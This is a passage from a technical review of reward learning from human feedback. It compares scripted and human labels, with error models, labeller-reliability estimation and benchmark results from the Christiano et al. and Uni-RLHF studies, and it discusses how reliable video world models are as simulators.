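A labeller can't easily spot such errors. For *Dream.exe* (2026), four people rated how physically plausible generated videos of robots looked. Across the video models tested, the ratings had almost no correlation with how often the motion accomplished the task (r = −0.03). *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared how, and at what stage, policies failed in seven simulators and in reference environments. It found that a simulator may get the failures wrong even when it gets the overall success rate right.

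An optimistic simulator is in some ways worse for reward learning than a blurry one. Rahtz and colleagues could tell contractors to draw 0 when a clip was too distorted to read, because the distortion was visible. No similar instruction can cover a sharp clip in which the car stays on the road when it should have skidded off. An optimistic simulator also removes the examples that should be labeled "unsafe".

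Xu and colleagues largely repaired their simulator by training it on failures. They altered successful action sequences, for instance by making the gripper let go too early, ran them on the real arm, and added the recordings to the training data. Afterwards, the volunteers judged none of the 15 failing clips to be successes. Extra training on successes alone didn't help, according to the researchers' automatic measure.

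This seems to conflict with the finding that removing unsafe recordings made no difference at the cliff edge. The two results are compatible if the need for unsafe recordings depends on whether the danger is visible before anything goes wrong. Careful explorers record plenty of views of a nearby cliff, but successful demonstrations contain nothing that looks like a cup slipping. Learning about dangers like the slipping cup requires real failures, preferably staged and inexpensive ones, as Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend, so the promise of learning about danger without ever encountering it does not fully hold.

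#### Longer clips and familiar places

The old visual problems also remain, but they now appear later in a clip or when the robot touches something. Ma and colleagues asked judges to mark the first obvious hallucination, such as an object vanishing or an arm jumping. On average, it came 70% of the way through an imagined run in their simulator and 42% in Guo and colleagues', but for stacking blocks even the better figure was only 43%. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes scenes that are typically stable until the robot makes contact, after which objects may change shape or disintegrate.

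Navigation involves less contact but more looking around, and tests of simulators that a user can walk through are less encouraging. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) lists colour drift, blurring and structural breakdown as typical of long runs. *LongWM-Bench* (2026) tested 12 such simulators, including Google DeepMind's Genie 3, and found all of them weak at showing how a scene should change over time. In 10 of the 11 simulators scored on revisited places, a place looked more like it had on the previous visit than on the first, which suggests that small changes accumulate. An apple could change in the same way if the agent turns away from it and then looks for it again.

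How much this matters depends on what people have to judge. The apple task ran 900 steps in 15 seconds, so its 50-step clips lasted less than a second and the planner looked less than two seconds ahead. Current simulators should be able to produce recognisable apples for that long, so blur would probably not be much of a problem if the study were repeated. Rahtz and colleagues had also hoped that people could watch an agent's whole episode in the simulator and decide whether the agent was safe to deploy, but their model was too poor for this. The Gemini Robotics Team's eight-second episodes come closer, and they are good enough to show which of two policies is better. Declaring a policy safe would also require the simulator to show the policy's failures, and it was least reliable at this in the recent tests.

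## How closely scripted labels match human labels

Rahtz and colleagues never had a script draw the sketches for their 3D task, so their results can't show how much worse the agent did by learning from people instead of a script. Researchers have studied this question in other tasks, either by building scripts that make human-like mistakes or by giving people and a script the same kind of query.

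These studies mostly measure how well an agent performs after learning from the answers, not how often human and scripted answers match. A person and a script can disagree on many queries and still produce equally good agents, as long as they disagree mainly about clips of nearly equal quality. But even a few disagreements can lead to very different agents if they are about the trap.

### Scripts with built-in mistakes

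Lee and colleagues start with a script that always prefers the segment with the higher total reward, then give it one fault at a time. One version answers partly at random, using the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap between the totals multiplied by a constant β. Its answers are completely random when β is 0, and its mistakes disappear as β grows. At β = 1, the value Lee and colleagues use, the script is wrong 38% of the time when the totals differ by 0.5, but less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. Other versions flip 10% of their answers, give too much weight to the end of a segment, skip a query when both segments are poor, or call two segments equal when their totals are close.

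Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Wrong answers, whether from flips or from the random formula, often led to poor performance. Skipped queries and ties did little harm, and on the harder walking task they worked better than perfect answers. A likely reason is that a perfect script must pick a winner even when two clips differ by a thousandth of a point and "equal" would be more accurate, and training treats that answer like any other win.

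Kim and colleagues adapt all five faults to good-or-bad labels on single segments. Their scripted users also judge simulated walking robots. Each user gives different weights to three qualities, such as steady posture, a straight course and the right speed. A segment is "good" if its weighted score, which lies between 0 and 1, is above 0.5.

| Fault | Comparing two segments | Judging one segment |
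|---|---|---|
| Random answers | More errors when the totals are close | More errors when S is close to 0.5 |
| Short-sightedness | Each step counts 10% less than the next | Each step counts 10% or 15% less than the next |
| Slips | Flips 10% of answers | Flips 10% or 20% of labels |
| Skipping | No answer if both totals are low | Drops 10% or 25% of labels at random |
| Ties | "Equal" if the totals are close | A label halfway between good and bad if S is within 0.1 or 0.2 of 0.5 |

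For each label, the program picks one of the five faults at random. The milder settings alter 16% of the labels and the harsher ones 28%.

The random answers are much less reliable here than in the original. S is never more than 0.5 from the cut-off, so even a flawless segment is labelled "good" only 62% of the time at the milder setting (β = 1) and 56% at the harsher one (β = 0.5). About a fifth of the labels are therefore close to coin tosses, whereas a person would surely label an excellent segment more reliably.

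But many of the altered labels aren't wrong, because a tie becomes a halfway label and a skipped label is dropped. Random answers and slips make roughly 10% to 12% of labels wrong at the milder setting and 13% to 14% at the harsher one. Most of the increase from 16% to 28% probably comes from missing and halfway labels, which Lee and colleagues found fairly harmless.

Kim and colleagues used these labels to test PREC, a method that sorts users with similar tastes into a few groups and learns one reward function for each group. It assigns each user to the group whose reward model best predicts that user's labels, refits the models and repeats. With 30 users and 50 or 100 labels from each, the group models generally worked better for users than one shared model or 30 separate ones, and this largely held at both noise levels.

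The advantage depended on labels being scarce. For a one-legged hopping robot, separate models gave the highest average satisfaction once each user had supplied 500 labels. The shared model served the least satisfied users well when there were few labels, but much worse as the number rose from 100 to 500 per user. Adding labels averages out labeling mistakes but not real differences in what users want, and a shared model can't distinguish between them.

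As in Lee and colleagues' scripts, each fault affects labels separately, so no simulated user keeps overlooking the same kind of danger or becomes stricter as the agent improves.

### Why slips do more damage when danger is rare

The harm from a given error rate also depends on how common each answer is. Suppose someone judges 1,000 states, of which 5% are unsafe, and presses the wrong button 10% of the time.

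| | Labelled "unsafe" | Labelled "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe states | 45 | 5 |
| 950 safe states | 95 | 855 |

Only 45 of the 140 "unsafe" labels (32%) are correct. More than 99% of the "safe" labels are correct, and overall accuracy is still 90%, so the high error rate among "unsafe" labels would not be apparent from overall accuracy alone.

How much these labelling errors harm the reward model depends on how many labels each part of the environment gets. If the model fits every label closely and has only one for each place, it will contain two false hazards for every real one, and the agent may find no route that seems safe. If many similar states share their labels, the model can learn that real hazards are labelled "unsafe" 90% of the time and safe places 10% of the time. A cut-off at 50%, like the one Chirra and colleagues use, then separates them correctly. Without a cut-off,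 a safe run of 1,000 steps would have a predicted cost of 100, above the limit of 40 in some of their navigation tasks.

Asking about every state three times and taking the majority answer would take 3,000 labels and raise the share of correct "unsafe" labels to 65%. Asking five times would take 5,000 labels and raise it to 86%. Asking again only about the 140 states already labelled "unsafe", and keeping those that get the same answer twice, would take only 140 more labels. About 50 "unsafe" labels would remain, 81% of them correct, but they would miss about 10 of the 50 real hazards, twice as many as before. All of these figures also hold only if a labeller who mislabels a state once is no more likely to mislabel it again.

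A single flip rate may be the wrong model. People probably miss a hazard more often than they report one that isn't there. If the labeller misses 10% of hazards but gives a false alarm on only 1% of safe states, 83% of the "unsafe" labels are right. To simulate a person labelling rare hazards, a script would need separate measured rates for misses and false alarms.

### Working out which labellers to trust

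If several people give labels, the learner can try to estimate how reliable each one is. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) tests this on small grid games, including Taxi, Frozen Lake and a simplified Pacman. After an episode, four simulated trainers judge some of the agent's actions right or wrong. A pretrained policy stands in for the expert, and the trainers give the correct verdict 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time.

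The method extends an earlier algorithm called Advise. Let C be the probability that a trainer is right, and let Δ be the number of times the trainer has called an action "right" in a given state minus the number of times the trainer has called it "wrong". The agent multiplies its own probability of taking the action by

(C / (1 − C))^Δ

and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. If Δ is 2, the factor is 81 for the best trainer, 2.25 for the one who is right 60% of the time, and 0.18 for the worst. Once the agent knows that a trainer is usually wrong, that trainer's praise counts against an action and is still useful.

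Advise requires C to be set in advance, but Erskine and colleagues estimate it together with the best actions. Trainers whose verdicts match the actions that currently look best get a higher C, which gives their verdicts more weight in deciding which actions are best. In Pacman, agents with C fixed at 0.8 did badly when the true value was different, while agents that estimated C did well at every value tested, from 0.2 to 0.8. When the true value was 0.8, fixing it worked slightly better than estimating it.

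The agent also chose to ask about the actions for which it was least certain whether they were the best available. The table gives the area under each learning curve, so a higher number means faster learning.

| Game | No feedback | Random queries | Queries about uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 |
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 |
| Frozen Lake, open map | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
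| Frozen Lake, slightly constrained | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| Frozen Lake, more constrained | 0.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| Frozen Lake, most constrained | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |

Feedback helped in every game, but choosing queries carefully made almost no difference in Taxi or on the slightly constrained lake. Careful choice helped most on the map where every successful route passes through several narrow gaps. Erskine and colleagues suggest that when many routes are good, the agent stays uncertain about which acceptable action is best and uses queries on choices that hardly matter. ReQueST's uncertainty queries have a similar weakness.

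These results don't transfer directly to reward learning, because the agent here also receives the game's real reward, and the feedback adjusts its policy instead of training a reward model. The real reward is independent evidence of whether a trainer is right, so the method can judge even a single trainer. An agent that has to learn its reward from labels can only check whether the labellers agree with one another, which can't reveal a mistake they all make.

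### Seven hundred human answers

These simulations can't measure how often real people make such mistakes, but an early test by Christiano and colleagues gives some idea. They trained eight simulated robots on 700 pairwise comparisons by people, and then on 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons by an error-free script. Depending on the task, the 700 human answers were worth between about 350 and 700 scripted ones. In most of the seven Atari games they tested, 5,500 human answers did as well as the same number of scripted answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 scripted ones.

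If random slips caused the whole shortfall, we can estimate how common they were. When answers are close to evenly split, flipping a share ε of them weakens the signal by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so the learner needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many answers. Needing 5,500 answers instead of 3,300 corresponds to flipping about 11% of them, and needing twice as many corresponds to about 15%. This crude calculation suggests that Lee and colleagues' choice of 10% was reasonable as an overall rate, but it doesn't show which queries people got wrong.

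Christiano and colleagues also allowed for slips in their reward model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance of a wrong answer therefore never falls below 5%, however obvious the better clip is. Suppose the clips' reward totals differ by 10 points and someone clicks on the wrong one. The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer a probability of about 0.005%, so it adds about 10 to the training loss and strongly affects the reward model, whereas with the allowance it adds only 3 to the loss.

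The comparison is less precise than it looks from the curves, because each human result comes from a single training run, while the scripted results are averages over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the games. One of the paper's authors labelled two of the robot tasks because time was short. The general pattern appears across many tasks, but a small difference on any one of them could be due to chance.

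### Crowd workers and mazes

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) later repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Uni-RLHF*, a benchmark with tasks closer to navigation and driving. About 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning compared pairs of recorded clips. The researchers trained reward models on either the workers' answers or a script's, then trained agents with offline algorithms, which learn from recordings without acting in the environment.

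In the maze tasks, a four-legged robot must reach a goal, and the true reward is 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. The table gives scores with the simplest reward network, averaged over six sets of maze recordings. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert.

| Offline algorithm | True reward | Scripted answers | Crowd answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| CQL | 50.7 | 29.3 | 37.1 |
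| TD3+BC | 19.3 | 28.4 | 23.8 |

Neither scripted nor human labels were consistently better, and the choice of algorithm mattered more than the choice of labeller. With a transformer reward model, crowd labels led to scores a few points higher than scripted labels under CQL and TD3+BC, and slightly lower under IQL.

The averages also hide large differences in both directions. With IQL and the simplest network, the agent scored 49.2 from scripted answers and 22.0 from crowd answers on one set of recordings from the largest maze. On another set from the same maze, it scored 40.8 from scripted answers and 49.9 from crowd answers. Each result comes from three random seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation is due to the labels.

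Agents trained on scripted and human labels can score similarly even if the labels differ. Offline algorithms keep the agent close to the behaviour in the recordings, so it may do fairly well even with a poor reward function. A control group with random labels would show how much the labels contributed to the score. TD3+BC scored close to zero in the medium and large mazes even with the true reward, so its results there provide no evidence about the labels.

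Some of the published figures look like copying errors. The benchmark reports the same mean and spread, 46.95 ± 11.91, for one maze under IQL with random queries and under CQL in the main results. The true-reward scores for a two-legged walking robot are also identical under two different algorithms. These repetitions don't affect the overall pattern in the mazes, but they are a reason not to rely on any single entry.

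### What makes human answers worse

Unclear instructions seem to cause much of the disagreement between crowd workers and experts. Yuan and colleagues measured how often the two groups agreed about clips of a car turning left at a junction. Agreement was lowest when the workers had only a description of the task. It rose when they also saw five examples with the experts' reasoning, and reached 98% when the researchers removed the work of unreliable labellers. Removing that work was partly bound to raise agreement, because the researchers judged reliability by agreement with experts. The improvement from the five examples is more informative, since it suggests that some of the workers' errors came from not knowing what the experts wanted.

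Short clips can also be hard to understand. In the Atari game Qbert, Christiano and colleagues' agent never got past the first level with human answers, and they suspect that clips of one or two seconds were too confusing to judge. They found that people needed some time to work out what was happening in even the shortest clips. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per answer, though less per frame. A script doesn't need context to label a clip, so experiments with scripted labels may favour segments that are too short for people to judge.

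Christiano and colleagues give two further explanations for the shortfall in the Atari games. Different contractors working on the same run may have applied different standards. They also worked at uneven rates, so many of their answers could come from one short stretch of the agent's training and cover only a few kinds of behaviour. Scripted labels arrive on schedule and are not affected by boredom, which some contractors felt while exploring Rahtz and colleagues' arena.

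Finally, people can judge only what they can see. The standard reward functions for the simulated robots penalise large joint forces, which a script can read exactly but a video doesn't show. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties before comparing scripted and human labels. This was fair to the human labellers, but it means the results apply only to rewards that depend on visible behaviour. A delivery robot's battery use or a car's brake wear would be as hard to judge from a clip as joint forces are.

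### When people are better teachers

Human answers clearly outperformed scripted ones on one of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, which involved a four-legged robot called Ant. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful for learning. Some of the advantage therefore came from the instructions, and a script with a better bonus might have done as well.

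The driving game Enduro is a clearer example. The player scores by passing other cars, which an untrained agent hardly ever does. If the agent passes no cars in either of two clips, the script labels them equal because their rewards are the same. People tended to prefer the clip in which the agent was making progress towards passing a car, so it could learn from their answers long before it passed one. It eventually outperformed a standard agent trained on the game's real score, although this too was a single run.

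People could also teach behaviour that the game doesn't score. An Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons made by the paper's authors to drive level with other cars for much of an episode, though changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

The human advantage almost disappeared when Yuan and colleagues used Enduro. Their agent scored 191.5 with crowd labels and 189.5 with scripted ones, a difference well within the variation between runs. The two results are compatible because their agent learned from recordings of a partly trained player, which presumably already contained plenty of overtaking, so it didn't have to discover overtaking by chance. Rewarding progress matters most when success is so rare that a script has nothing to reward.

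The same benchmark includes three scenarios from the driving simulator SMARTS. The researchers wrote a reward function for these scenarios and revised it several times. Its eight parts include distance covered, collisions and lane changes. The table gives the share of trips on which the car reached its goal.

| Scenario | Hand-written reward | Scripted answers | Crowd answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising on a three-lane road | 71% | 55% | 62% |
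| Other cars cutting in | 85% | 81% | 80% |
| Left turn at a junction | 53% | 52% | 70% |

On average, crowd answers did as well as the hand-written reward and better than the script, but this is mostly due to the left turn. In the other two scenarios, the hand-written reward led to success on 78% of trips and crowd answers on 71%. That gap is small given that the crowd had no special training and experts had tuned the hand-written reward.

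Yuan and colleagues show one left turn in which a slower car is waiting ahead. The car trained on the hand-written reward brakes too late and hits it, while the car trained on crowd answers stops and waits. The way the script scores clips may explain part of the advantage of crowd labels over scripted ones. The reward includes a point for each unit of distance, so a car that covers 20 units during a clip scores 20 points more than one that waits. The 40-point penalty for a collision counts only if the crash happens before the clip ends. A person can see the crash coming and prefer the car that waits. But this doesn't explain why the agent trained directly on the hand-written reward did no better than the agent trained on the script's labels, since its training took later crashes into account.

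Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used scripted comparisons on seven of their eight benchmark tasks. On the eighth, which used recordings from the training of a one-legged hopping robot, scripted answers remained ineffective with every method they tried, even in large numbers, so they used human answers instead. With those answers, their own method, which uses a video model to extend ten labelled pairs to thousands of similar unlabelled ones, scored 91.1, compared with 87.5 for the true reward. Their average for walking and hopping tasks therefore mixes human and scripted labels.

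Yuan and colleagues got more mixed results on recordings of the same kind. With IQL and the simplest reward network, the agent scored 87.1 using crowd answers and 70.1 using scripted ones. With a transformer as the reward model, the score using crowd answers fell to 22.7. Human answers can therefore look much better or much worse than scripted ones, depending on the reward network.

All of these tests with people use pairwise comparisons, and the gap between scripted and human labels could well be wider for good-or-bad labels. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than numerical scores. Like a numerical score, a good-or-bad label is an absolute judgement, so the labeller has to apply the same standard to every clip.

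Good-or-bad labels may also remove people's main advantage over a script. Someone comparing two Enduro clips can prefer the one where the car is gaining on its rival, even if neither car overtakes. If "good" means overtaking, both clips are bad, and the person's labels give no more information than a script's would. The contractors in the 3D apple task faced this limit when they could mark a moment "good" only if the agent ate an apple. Labelers could instead be told to mark any progress as good, but then a car could keep earning reward by repeatedly closing in on its rival and dropping back.
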